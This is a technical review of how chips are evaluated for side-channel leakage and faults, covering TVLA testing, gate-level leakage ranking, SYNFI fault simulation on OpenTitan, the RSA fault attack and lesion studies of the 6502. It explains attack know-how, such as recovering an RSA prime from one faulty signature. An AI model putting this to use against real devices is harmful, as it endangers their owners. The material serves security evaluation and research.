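Even with enough traces, a test can only find the kinds of leak it is designed to detect. Whitnall and Oswald borrow the idea of coverage from software engineering, where it means the share of a program that the tests execute. They ask which side channels, internal values, forms of leakage, moments and inputs the laboratory has covered. AES-128 has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and plaintext, so any laboratory samples a minute fraction. The 2016 standard used one key, one fixed plaintext and a small set of named values, and it examined each moment separately.

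The t-test also compares only averages, so it can miss the leak that arises when a masked chip handles both shares of a secret bit at once. *Beyond TVLA* describes a chi-squared test that compares whole distributions, though its result depends on how the analyst sorts the readings into bins. It also describes a test that trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. Testers can also square each reading's distance from the average before running the usual t-test.

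A device can also pass because the experiment is broken. *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing* (Goodwill, 2017), a talk for test laboratories, lists disconnected wires, amplifiers left off, probes that have moved, and processing errors that pair each trace with the data of the next encryption. All of these weaken or destroy the signal, so the device passes. Goodwill's remedy is a positive control, a known leak that the equipment must detect before anyone trusts a negative result. The ciphertext is a convenient control because chips seldom protect it. On a masked chip, the tester can also switch off the random number generator, which keeps the masks fixed, and check that the leak appears.

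*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) states that a pass shows only that a particular configuration of the test detected no leakage. That configuration includes the sampling rate, the noise and the number of traces.

### The second edition

In January 2024 ISO and IEC replaced the 2016 standard with *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024). The new edition lists three main changes: test methods updated in line with research, requirements numbered so that laboratories can trace them, and an added introduction on how much security to expect from a pass.

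The new introduction concedes much of what the critics had said about passing the test. The method gives "low to medium" assurance and cannot reach a high level, because the laboratory treats the device as a closed box and does not take account of implementation details, including countermeasures such as random masking. Attackers with greater resources or more sophisticated methods may still succeed against a device that has passed. ISO/IEC also advise that pass/fail criteria should depend on the type of device, since a simple chip behaves more predictably than one with a complex software stack.

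Whitnall and Oswald's error rates apply only to the 2016 edition, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also note. Applying them to the second edition would require checking its thresholds and sample sizes. Searches in December 2026 found no comparable statistical analysis of that edition. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has been preparing rules on which of these tests to accept for federal certification. Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2021) presented a draft for public comment, and NIST was still working on the rules in January 2025. Researchers continue to use the original threshold of 4.5, as the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* illustrates.

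### Conformance tests and attacks

The case for a conformance test like TVLA is largely practical, because a certification scheme must test many products at moderate cost. Goodwill and colleagues reached a verdict on each of their three devices in under six hours, and a laboratory can automate the procedure. The operator needs no skill in mounting attacks, and two laboratories should get similar results from the same device. The test also doesn't go out of date when someone publishes a new attack, as long as the attack exploits a kind of leak the test already covers.

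Common Criteria, the international scheme used for smart cards, relies on attacks instead. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. An industry group maintains a confidential list of attacks for laboratories to try. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it requires, so they can compare products. They also work with the vendor, which lets them focus on the design's weak points. This approach takes more work than a conformance test, and the outcome depends on the evaluator. The group gives no scientific grounds for including or excluding an attack, and the best attack on a given product may be a combination that is not on the list.

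Both approaches can use a leakage test, but its errors have different consequences in each. If the laboratory goes on to attack the leaks it finds, a false alarm wastes some of its time, and a missed leak may do little harm because one successful attack on any other leak is enough to reject the product. If the laboratory stops after the leakage test, as in the conformance approach, a missed leak can put an insecure device on the market. The conformance approach therefore needs much higher statistical power, which the 2016 standard did not provide. Azouaoui and colleagues suspect that the standard's trace counts came from an older standard written with attacks in mind.

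A masked version of AES published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, illustrates the risk of relying on leakage tests. Tests with up to 100,000 measurements detected no leakage. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked it with fewer than 2,000 measurements and narrowed the 128-bit key to under 2³² candidates, few enough for a computer to try them all. They had the source code and, while preparing the attack, knew both the key and the random masks. This let them model the chip's countermeasures separately and defeat them one at a time.

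An outsider would not have had the masks, and Azouaoui and colleagues accept that the attack becomes substantially harder without such knowledge. They still propose that evaluators begin with an attacker who knows everything about the product, then remove one advantage at a time and report how much harder the attack becomes. Evaluators can define this worst case more easily than a "realistic" attacker, whose abilities change over time. The approach also shows how much a product's security depends on keeping its design secret, and this varies. In an unprotected implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography, an attacker who knew only the multiplication algorithm could exploit about 46% of the leakage that depended on the key.

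## Ranking the gates of an encryption chip by leakage

Simulating a chip before manufacture can identify the gate behind a leak, which power measurements on the finished chip cannot do. In *Gate-Level Side-Channel Leakage Assessment with Architecture Correlation Analysis*, Kiaei, Yao and colleagues (2022) use such a simulation to rank the parts of a chip by how much each contributes to a leak.

The method, called Architecture Correlation Analysis, starts from the designer's source code for the circuit. A synthesis program turns this code into a netlist, which lists the chip's cells and the wires between them. A cell is a ready-made block of one or more gates, such as a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Other programs then simulate the netlist on chosen inputs, record every change on every wire and estimate the power draw.

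These estimates contain no measurement noise, so a few hundred to a few thousand runs are enough. Yao, Tufan and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method in *Pre-silicon Architecture Correlation Analysis (PACA)*. They compared 500 simulated traces of an AES circuit with 500,000 traces from the manufactured chip, and the correlation peaks fell in the same time interval in both.

### Finding the moments, then the cells

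Kiaei and colleagues use the chip's total power to find when it leaks, then examine the cells at those moments using the record of wire changes, which the simulation produces anyway. Simulating a separate power trace for every cell would be the most direct approach, but they found that it takes about ten times as long and ten thousand times as much disk space.

In the first stage, the simulator divides time into short frames and averages the power within each. The analyst uses the known key to calculate the leakage model's prediction for each input, then correlates these predictions with the chip's total power in each frame across all the inputs. The frames in which this correlation passes a threshold in either direction form the leakage time interval.

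The second stage scores each cell within the interval. For cell i and input j, K_ij is +1 if the cell's output switches and −1 if it doesn't. H_j is the model's prediction, coded in the same way. The scores are:

C_i = Σ_j K_ij H_j

F_i = C_i × P_i / P_T

C_i is the number of inputs on which the cell and the model agree, minus the number on which they disagree. F_i weights this by the cell's share of the power, where P_i is the cell's average power during the interval and P_T is the total for all cells. The cells and numbers in this example are invented:

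| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | C_i | P_i / P_T | F_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | | |
| Cell A | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cell B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Cell C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

Cell C draws the most power but switches every time, so it reveals nothing. Cell A follows the model perfectly, but cell B ranks above it because B draws four times as much power. Weighting by power may matter little in practice. In *SoC Root Canal!*, Kiaei and Schaumont (2022) dropped it from a later version of the method because it had only a minor effect on the ranking's accuracy and took a lot of computation.

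Yao and colleagues tried the method on a circuit with a known answer. The 406-cell circuit combined a key byte with a plaintext byte, stored the result in a register and passed it to an S-box. They used the stored value as the leakage model, so the register should have ranked highest, and the flip-flop for the bit they tested did. When they removed the register, the highest scores moved to the first layer of logic in the S-box.

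### The leaky cells of an AES coprocessor

Kiaei and colleagues then analysed an AES coprocessor with 9,640 cells, a block of hardware that performs encryption for a main processor. They simulated the encryption of 1,024 random plaintexts under one key and used the Hamming weight of the first S-box output as the leakage model. Each trace had 512 frames, with 64 per clock cycle.

With a threshold of 0.2, they flagged 230 of the 512 frames. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03 with 1,024 inputs. Within those frames they flagged 412 cells, or 4.3% of the total.

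A list of cells with names like g136941 is of little use to a designer. The synthesis program can record which line of source code each cell came from, and the researchers used these records to trace the flagged cells to 47 places in the code.

| Part of the design | Flagged cells |
|---|---|
| Encryption module | 204 |
| S-boxes | 130 |
| Decryption module | 29 |
| Bus interface | 22 |
| Top level | 5 |
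| Key memory | 1 |
| Not traced | 21 |

Most of these cells are where a designer would look first, but the bus interface was a surprise because it connects the coprocessor to the rest of the chip and has no part in calculating the S-box. The leak came from its IV register, which is meant to hold the initialisation vector, a starting value that some modes of encryption combine with the message. The register's input was wired to the output of the encryption module, which carries the final ciphertext but also carries intermediate values, including each S-box output, while the encryption is running. This wiring exposed the register to secret values it did not need.

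### Subtracting the flagged cells

To check the list, Kiaei and colleagues ran the simulation again and recorded the power of every cell separately. They subtracted the power of the 412 flagged cells from the total, then attacked the key byte with correlation analysis, first on the original traces and then on the reduced ones. The correct key stood out after about 75 of the original traces, compared with at least 250 of the reduced ones.

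This supports the ranking because the method's prediction could have failed. If the leak had been spread evenly over the chip, removing 4.3% of the cells would have made little difference to the attack. The check also used the power each cell drew on each input, which had not been used to compute the cells' switching scores.

But the published comparison covers only the full and the reduced traces. The flagged cells may draw more power than average, and subtracting 412 other cells with the same total power would have shown how much of the effect came from power draw alone. The attack also used the same leakage model that had selected the cells, so the result is not evidence about leaks that follow a different model.

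The remaining leak is substantial. The number of traces an attack needs grows roughly as the inverse square of the correlation, so an increase from 75 to 250 means that the correlation fell to about 55% of its original value. The other 9,228 cells together still leaked the key byte, although each contributed too little to be flagged. Protecting only the flagged cells would have made the attack harder without stopping it.

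Subtracting those cells is also only a calculation, because a real chip cannot work without them. Yao and colleagues came closer to a physical repair. In their S-box circuit, they isolated the top-ranked flip-flop from the main power supply with switched capacitors and simulated the modified circuit at the transistor level. The correlation for the tested bit fell well below the detection threshold. That one cell accounted for most of the leak, but the circuit was tiny and the test covered only one bit.

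### Different tests, different lists

Kiaei and colleagues found the 412 cells using one leakage model and 64 frames per clock cycle. When they repeated the analysis of the coprocessor with 2 frames per cycle, they flagged only 122 cells, all but one of which were among the 412. Each frame is then longer and averages over many more switching events, which hides the effect of some cells, but the power simulation took 26 minutes instead of more than two hours. They suggest using long frames for a quick first look.

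The researchers also ran a non-specific test with two groups of inputs. The first group used random plaintexts and keys. For the second, they chose plaintexts and keys that would make the cipher's entire 128-bit state zero in round 6. To score the cells, they replaced the model's prediction H_j with the group label, +1 or −1.

| Test on the AES coprocessor | Cells flagged | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|
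| First S-box output, 64 frames per cycle | 412 | 4.3% |
| First S-box output, 2 frames per cycle | 122 | 1.3% |
| Zero or random state in round 6 | 2,812 | 29% |

The third list is long because forcing 128 bits to zero changes the activity of almost everything that handles the state. Its cells behave differently in the two groups, but an attacker could not necessarily use each of them to recover a key. The S-box lists are closer to a real attack, though they cover only one byte. The claim that a small minority of cells causes most of the leakage therefore holds when the test targets that byte, but is much weaker when it targets the whole state.

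Kiaei and Schaumont found an even wider range on a system of 29,872 cells. They flagged 9,665 cells when they compared a key of all zeros with a key of all ones, and 68 when they tested a masked AES program.

The short list exposed a serious flaw. The program hid two secret bytes, a and b, with the same random mask m, and stored a ⊕ m and then b ⊕ m in memory. Both passed through one register in the bus interface. When the second replaced the first, the bits that flipped were:

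(a ⊕ m) ⊕ (b ⊕ m) = a ⊕ b

The mask cancels out, so the power draw depends on the unmasked bytes. Each value is safe on its own, and the program never combines them. The leak comes from the order in which the values pass through shared hardware, and a programmer could remove the leak by storing random data between them.

Sajadi, Zidaric and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Comparison and Improvement of Pre-silicon Leakage Analysis Tools*, point out that a small shift in the first-stage threshold changes which moments count as leaking, which may also reorder the cells. They implemented the method independently on a processor and a different AES coprocessor, using a more modern manufacturing technology. Under their narrow leakage model, which tracked one bit of the AES state, a few cells again dominated in both designs, and the top-ranked cell in each was a flip-flop that stored this bit.

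### Leaks while software loads the key

A coprocessor is normally part of a larger chip, so Kiaei and colleagues repeated the analysis on a complete small system with 29,575 cells, in which a processor copies the plaintext and the key to the coprocessor, starts it and collects the ciphertext. They used the Hamming weight of plaintext ⊕ key, the first value that AES computes, as the leakage model. They flagged 91 of 710 frames and 1,298 of the cells (4.4%).

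Most of the leaky frames came before encryption started, while the software was loading the key. The program sent the plaintext first, then reused the same processor register for the key. When part of the key overwrote part of the plaintext, the number of bits that flipped was the Hamming weight of the two XORed together. The processor therefore leaked a combination of plaintext and key that no instruction had computed.

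The same thing happened deeper in the processor. The highest-ranked cell belonged to a register that passes results from the arithmetic unit to the next processing stage. The unit adds its two inputs even when the current instruction doesn't use the sum, so traces of the data also reach the register. Some flagged cells were in peripherals such as the serial port, which had no role in the encryption but shared the wiring that carried the key and the plaintext.

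Yao and colleagues found similar leaks in another processor. They had disabled its data cache, a small fast memory, but a buffer inside the cache stayed active and leaked the data on its way to the coprocessor. A memory that logs recent instructions also leaked, and the data could remain there long after the program had finished with it.

The counts for individual modules may be inaccurate. The synthesis program attributed 332 of the 1,298 flagged cells to the arithmetic unit, more than to any other module. Kiaei and Schaumont later noticed that, on a very similar system, the program wrongly attributed many gates to this unit because optimisation merges and rearranges logic. They instead located each gate by the registers before and after it, which remain after optimisation and keep their names.

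### From a leaking cycle to an instruction

Gate-level simulation is slow when the encryption runs in software. A coprocessor finishes an AES encryption in a few dozen clock cycles or fewer, but the AES program that Sajadi and colleagues ran on Ibex, a small open-source processor, took about 10,000. Architecture Correlation Analysis of 600 traces took them 72 days, nearly all of it spent estimating power. They cut this to under two hours by counting switching events instead of simulating power over time.

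SPARC, which Nešković and colleagues published in July 2026, saves time by working with larger units, such as whole adders, and by ignoring activity that the key cannot influence. It attaches a marker to the key and follows the marker through the processor. A bit of signal s counts as potentially leaking at cycle t if it has just changed and carries the marker:

leak(s, t) = (s[t] ⊕ s[t−1]) AND marker(s, t)

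On Ibex, only about 16% of all signals both lay on such a path and switched during the run. SPARC adds up the activity in each clock cycle and applies the t-test, with the usual limit of 4.5, to runs under two different keys. This identifies the leaking cycles. Within each leaking interval W, it then ranks the signals by how many of their bits differ between the keys:

Δ_s = Σ_{t in W} HW(s_K₀[t] ⊕ s_K₁[t])

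Here s_K₀[t] and s_K₁[t] are the signal's values under the two keys, and HW is the Hamming weight. Finally, SPARC looks up which instruction the processor was executing at the time and finds the corresponding line in the program.

Nešković and colleagues tested three processors, each running unmasked AES, masked AES and unmasked ML-KEM. The times in the table cover the whole analysis.

| Processor | Type | Both versions of AES | ML-KEM |
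|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 32-bit, two-stage | 1 min 25 s | 13 min 34 s |
| Rocket | 64-bit, five-stage | 13 min 45 s | 4 h 14 min |
| Proteus | 32-bit, executes instructions out of order | 24 min 34 s | 10 h 4 min |

All nine combinations exceeded the limit. The most interesting was masked AES on Proteus, because the mask should have prevented any leak at a single moment. SPARC traced the strongest leak to signals in the memory bus, the buffer that tracks unfinished instructions, and the unit that predicts jumps in the program. It linked these signals to four instructions in functions that copy data and combine it with the key. The researchers conclude that the processor lacks a proper mechanism for loading keys and that its internal design undermines the masking.

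The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second because of how the test forms its groups. Since the plaintexts are random, X ⊕ K and the S-box output each take every value equally often whatever the key byte K is, so the output's Hamming weight averages four under both keys. A comparison of averages therefore misses the S-box leak that differential power analysis exploits. It does respond to anything that depends on the key alone. For example, an unmasked key travelling from memory would separate the groups even if the masking worked perfectly afterwards.

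Masking also complicates the ranking of signals. The paired runs use the same random masks, so the masks cancel if Δ_s compares two such runs, as they did in the shared bus register. A correctly masked value can then score highly even though it reveals nothing by itself.

Nešković and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. SPARC cannot assess parts of the processor that the chosen inputs never activate. It also leaves out glitches, the brief extra switching while a signal settles, although gate-level simulation can capture them. On Proteus, several instructions are in progress at once, so SPARC reports a set of candidates instead of a single source of leakage. The researchers have not yet checked its attributions against a gate-level simulation, and they report no counterpart to the subtraction test on the AES coprocessor.

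## Causing errors in chips whose design is known

Power analysis records a chip while it is working correctly. Errors in a chip's computation can also reveal its secrets. *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed this with an argument about RSA, a widely used scheme for signing messages.

An RSA signer holds two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N. The scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out p and q from N. To sign a message, the signer raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by N. Most implementations do this calculation once for p and once for q, then combine the two results, which is about four times as fast.

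Suppose an error spoils the calculation for p but not the one for q. The faulty signature Ŝ then leaves the same remainder as the correct signature S when divided by q, but not when divided by p. The difference between them is a multiple of q and not of p, so its greatest common divisor with N is one of the secret primes:

gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q

In a toy case, p is 7, q is 11 and N is 77. With a secret power of 43, the correct signature for the message 2 is 30. If an error changes the result for p from 2 to 3, the device outputs 52. The difference is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is q.

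The attacker does not need to know what went wrong, or how often, as long as the errors affected only one half of the calculation. In *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), an expanded version of the paper, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton credited the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra with a further improvement that requires only one faulty signature and the message, without a correct signature for comparison. They estimated that an attacker would need about 1,000 faulty signatures to break RSA without the short cut, and 10,000 faulty runs to break one identification protocol. They still called the attacks theoretical and knew of no published physical experiments, but two decades later fault attacks on embedded devices were common.

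A simple defence is to check every result before it leaves the device. This is easy for RSA signatures, because anyone can raise a signature to the public exponent and see whether the message comes back. Most circuits on a chip have no such formula defining a correct output, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a fault does harm must first write down what the circuit may and may not do.

### Simulated faults in a security chip

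*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to OpenTitan, an open-source chip that stores keys and helps a computer start up securely. The work was done on the chip's netlist, before manufacture. Much of the protection against faults consists of duplicate circuits, which synthesis programs remove to save space, so a defence that looks sound in the source code may be missing from the chip.

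The program SYNFI models a fault by changing the logic function of a gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Replacing it with an AND gate inverts every output, which represents a momentary flip of one bit. Replacing it with a constant 0 or 1 represents an output that is stuck. The engineer chooses how many gates fail at once, and SYNFI can try every gate and every combination of gates in the chosen circuit.

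For each fault, SYNFI builds an intact copy and a faulty copy of the circuit and connects them to the same inputs. The engineer fixes some of the inputs and states the correct output, E. A solver then searches the possible values of the remaining inputs for a case that meets this condition:

O = E and A = 0 and O′ ≠ E and A′ = 0

O and A are the output and alarm signal of the intact copy, and O′ and A′ are those of the faulty one. Nasahl and colleagues call a fault effective if it can make the output wrong without setting off the alarm. A fault that sets off the alarm does not count, because the defence has worked.

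The engineer can also choose one dangerous output, D, and replace the condition O′ ≠ E with O′ = D. The search then finds only faults that produce that result, such as access to the chip's debugging functions. The two conditions resemble the non-specific and specific leakage tests, respectively.

SYNFI's search finds every effective fault within the limits the engineer sets, which is a much stronger guarantee than a leakage test gives. But SYNFI does not model delays between gates or disturbances shorter than a clock cycle, and later design steps may alter the netlist again. It also does not cover attacks in which the attacker learns something from a fault that leaves the output unchanged.

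### Weak spots and repairs

Nasahl and colleagues worked with the OpenTitan team to select some of the most security-critical blocks. The AES block had no protection against faults, but the life cycle controller did. This controller determines whether the chip is in normal use or back at the manufacturer with its debugging functions open. The researchers also examined the processor, Ibex, and two general-purpose building blocks. They report each experiment separately and give no overall count of weak spots. The table shows a selection of the results.

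| Circuit | Harmful outcome | Faults at once | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES round counter, original | any wrong count | 1 | 56% of 18 |
| AES round counter, repaired | wrong count, no alarm | 2 | 0.13% of 34,652 |
| AES "output valid" signal, original | signal turns on early | 1 | 84% of 31 |
| AES control circuit, repaired | signal turns on early, no alarm | 1 | 0% of 573 |
| AES control circuit, repaired | signal turns on early, no alarm | 2 | 0% of 170,982 |
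| AES control circuit, repaired | signal turns on early, no alarm | 3 | 0.02% of 35.2 million |
| Life cycle controller, three password checks | a check passes without the password | 1 | 0% of 972 |
| Life cycle controller, attempt counter | counter fails to advance | 1 | 18% of 853 |
| Ibex program counter | any wrong address | 1 | 78% of 557 |

The percentages depend on how many gates in the chosen circuit are harmless when faulted, and an attacker would aim for the harmful ones, so the percentages are not probabilities of a successful attack. The smallest number of simultaneous faults that does harm is a better measure of protection.

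By that measure, the original AES block was weak in three places. A single fault in the round counter could end the encryption early, which makes the cipher easier to break. A fault in the "output valid" signal, which indicates that a result is ready, could expose intermediate values to software. A fault in the register that stores the current step could make the block skip a step, because the codes for some steps differed by only one bit.

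The repair to the round counter added a second counter that runs downwards. In a ten-round encryption, the two values must always add up to 10. If the counters are at 3 and 7, a fault that changes the 3 to a 9 makes the sum 16 and triggers the alarm. After this repair, no single fault could change the count undetected in the state that Nasahl and colleagues tested. They also represented the "output valid" signal by three bits instead of one, 011 for on and 100 for off, so that an attacker must flip all three. Three copies of the control circuit compute these bits separately. The steps received codes that differ in at least three bits. Together, the repairs made the control circuit more than four times its original size.

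SYNFI also found a weakness that the synthesis program had introduced and that nobody would have seen by reading the source code. The life cycle controller sends the command to erase the chip's memory as a four-bit code, 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so an attacker should have to flip four bits. But the first and last bits are always equal, and so are the middle two, so the program had merged the four registers into two. Two faults were then enough to suppress the command. Instructing the program to leave those registers unchanged restored the intended protection.

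Some effective faults did not lead to a repair. The life cycle controller counts attempts to change the chip's state and locks after 24. The codes for 23 and 24 differ in three bits, but a single gate fed the circuits for all three, so one fault could stop the counter from advancing. Nasahl and colleagues judged the attack impractical because it gives the attacker only one extra attempt. They write in summary that every protected block withstands or detects any single fault, but this counter is an exception. The general-purpose counter is another, because one fault in a signal shared by both copies could go unnoticed, a weakness the designers had already documented.

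The engineer's description of what the circuit should be doing can also be too loose. In the first test of the repaired control circuit, SYNFI reported that a single fault could still turn on the "output valid" signal. The researchers had left two control signals unspecified, and the solver had assigned them values that made the attack possible. When the researchers fixed both signals at their values for the state under study, without changing the netlist or the fault model, SYNFI no longer found any effective faults.

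### Disabling the transistors of a games processor

A few years earlier, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) had disturbed a chip to find out whether the standard methods of brain research would explain a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which made an exact simulation possible.

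One of the methods was the lesion study, in which a researcher damages a part of the brain and sees which abilities are impaired. Jonas and Kording applied it to the chip by forcing each of its 3,510 main transistors permanently on, one at a time, while the processor started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They recorded whether the game drew its first picture.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Transistors |
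|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The last row is easy to misread. If disabling a transistor stops *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, a typical lesion study would suggest that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as adding bits, that are not specific to any game. The chip's designers also could not have had these games in mind, since the processor went on sale in 1975 and the oldest of the three games dates from 1978.

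A general-purpose part can look specific to one program. Suppose a fault stops the processor's adder from carrying a 1 from the lower four bits of a byte to the upper four. The sum 5 + 9 still gives 14, because it doesn't need that carry, but 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs the carry before its first picture, the fault stops only *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game, or a program that isn't a game, might need the carry too.

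The count of 186 therefore depends as much on the three games as on the chip. Jonas and Kording left out a fourth game, *Asteroids*, because it did not reliably produce pictures in the simulator. Including it could have moved transistors to a different row of the table.

The first row needs the same care. A transistor that matters only when the player loses a life would count as having no effect, because the test ended with the first picture. Jonas and Kording write of removing transistors, but they forced each one on, which SYNFI would treat as a different fault from forcing it off. Some of the 1,565 may have shown no effect because they were already on whenever their state mattered.

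Recording the transistors' activity without disturbing them was no more revealing. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they show as examples were not directly related to that brightness. They suspected that the switching rates and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

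### The role of a specification

Both studies started from a complete wiring diagram, changed how parts of the circuit behaved and recorded the result. Jonas and Kording changed one transistor at a time, while Nasahl and colleagues also tested several faults at once. Nasahl and colleagues had a specification, so they could tell which results mattered. They knew that one signal must stay off until the encryption is complete, and they could identify the line of source code that a harmful fault had undermined. Jonas and Kording deliberately worked from behaviour alone, as a brain researcher has to, and checked whether a picture appeared.

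If a fault in a protected AES block sets off the alarm and the chip stops encrypting, the fault is harmless under SYNFI's definition and counts as evidence that the defence works. The measure in the games study would instead count the same fault as a loss of function, and the gate would be listed among the parts the chip needs in order to encrypt.

With a specification of the 6502's adder, Jonas and Kording could have tested every possible input for each transistor they damaged in the lesion study. The adder combines two bytes and an incoming carry, so there are only 131,072 inputs. The tests would produce findings such as "this fault loses the carry from the lower four bits", which would hold whatever program the chip was running. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the processor contained any, and that they would have learned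 more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions it was executing.

The lesion data are correct. They show which transistors, when stuck on, prevent which of three games from starting, and someone who only wanted to stop *Donkey Kong* could use the list as it stands. The mistake is in labeling a transistor with the game's name, which turns a result from one experiment into a claim about what the part is for. *Donkey Kong* names the whole program, and nothing in the experiment shows that the chip is divided up by program.

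Brown (2014) had already made the same complaint about lesion studies in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. Brown imagines a researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects those with a faulty display. The damage overlaps at the video card, so the researcher concludes that the video card is necessary for the display. This is correct but doesn't explain how the computer works.

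In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues respond to the microprocessor study by asking for better analysis of behaviour. In their view, interventions test whether a part has a causal role, while understanding comes from first breaking the behaviour down into its component processes. Starting a game, for example, involves fetching instructions, doing arithmetic and writing to memory, so testing only whether the game starts cannot show which of these a lesion has damaged. Careful study of a task can therefore supply part of what a specification would have provided, but not all of it, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as Krakauer and colleagues stress.

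It is debatable how far the result applies beyond the 6502. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor and that they tested the methods in a naive form. A processor may also be an unusually hard case for this kind of labelling, since its designers built it to run any program. But researchers still cite the study as a warning. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies it to the analysis of AI systems and describes the game-specific transistors as doing generic work that one program happens to use and another does not.

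Research on prompt injection falls somewhere between the two chip studies. Researchers can define the harmful outcome as the model carrying out a task that its user did not request, but they have no specification for the model's internal parts. If they switch off an attention head and the model stops complying with the injected instruction, they know that the head mattered in those runs, but not yet what its function is.

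### Parts that back each other up

Even with a good specification, changing one part at a time can fail to show which parts matter. The repaired AES control circuit contains three copies of the same logic, and none of the 573 single faults turned on the "output valid" signal unnoticed. The gates still matter to the signal's security because they protect it jointly. The harmful combinations appeared only when three gates failed together.

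Single faults do reveal the points that the copies share. Examples are the gate that fed three bits of the attempt counter and the shared signals of the general-purpose counter. In the repaired round counter, a successful attack needed one fault in the alarm logic and another in a register that all the copies read. Searching with single faults therefore works well for finding bottlenecks but poorly for finding parts that have a substitute.

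Parts can also work against each other. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the microprocessor study with a neural network of 19 neurons that played *Space Invaders*. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection one at a time, then many combinations.

Removing one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection, but removing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The neuron's output stood for "do nothing". Another neuron kept driving it, and the self-connection suppressed it. When only the self-connection was removed, "do nothing" was selected over the other moves and the player stood still. Removing the whole neuron made "do nothing" unavailable, so the network played as before. Cutting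 the driving connection made no difference by itself, but cutting it together with the self-connection restored normal play.

In the following invented summary of the two situations, 1 means that the system works and 0 that it fails.

| Parts removed | Two copies of the same part | A driver and its brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First copy, or driver | 1 | 1 |
| Second copy, or brake | 1 | 0 |
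| Both | 0 | 1 |

Removing one part at a time makes each copy look useless and the brake look essential. The last row shows that the system actually needs at least one copy, and needs the brake only while the driver is present.

Fakhar and Hilgetag summarise such combinations with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The calculation starts with all parts removed, puts them back in every possible order, and averages the change each part makes when it returns. In the table, each copy and the brake get a value of 0.5, while the driver gets −0.5, although removing the driver alone changed nothing. In the real network, the brake also had a high positive value and the driving connection a large negative one, which the single removals had missed.

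The network's connections were fixed during these experiments, so it could not learn to compensate for the damage. The second removal restored play because of how the parts were wired. Such effects can arise in many more ways in large language models, where, for example, later layers can compensate for a missing part.

As Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. Shapley values for every transistor in the 6502 running *Donkey Kong* would account for joint effects, but they would still describe the transistors in terms of a game. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the brake's mechanism by then examining the activity of the few neurons they had identified from the values.

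The number of combinations also grows very quickly. The 6502's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion groups of three. Even for their tiny network, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings. Nasahl and colleagues kept the search manageable by extracting small circuits, but testing three simultaneous faults in the AES control circuit still took 38 hours on a 72-core server. For one larger circuit, they stopped after a million combinations.

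A specification also helps because it can set how many simultaneous faults the chip must withstand. If the limit is two, testing every single fault and every pair shows whether the circuit meets the requirement in the state under test. Lesion studies have no such limit on how many parts to remove together. Even if removing any one or two parts leaves the behaviour unchanged, it may still depend on a group of three and change only when all three are removed.

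## Interpretability methods applied to networks that attack chips

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network but usually have no specification for what the weights compute. Networks trained to attack chips are a partial exception, because the cipher's equations restrict how a network can get from a power trace to a secret.

Researchers have used deep neural networks for side-channel attacks since 2016. These are usually profiling attacks, which require a copy of the target device. The attacker records traces from the copy under known keys, calculates the S-box output for each trace, and trains a network to predict that output. The network then processes traces from the target, and the attacker combines its predictions over many encryptions until one value of the key byte is clearly the most likely. *SoK* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025) reports that the best of these attacks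 can break several targets with a single trace. Evaluation laboratories also use the technique, and the German information-security office BSI published guidelines for it in 2024. But a successful attack shows only that the chip leaks, so the evaluator can't tell the designer which operation to fix.

### A task with a known answer

The secret in such an attack is usually one byte. The analyst can calculate it for every trace from the plaintext and the key, so labelling requires no judgement. On a masked chip, the equations also show that a successful network must extract information about both shares, the mask and the masked S-box output, and combine them.

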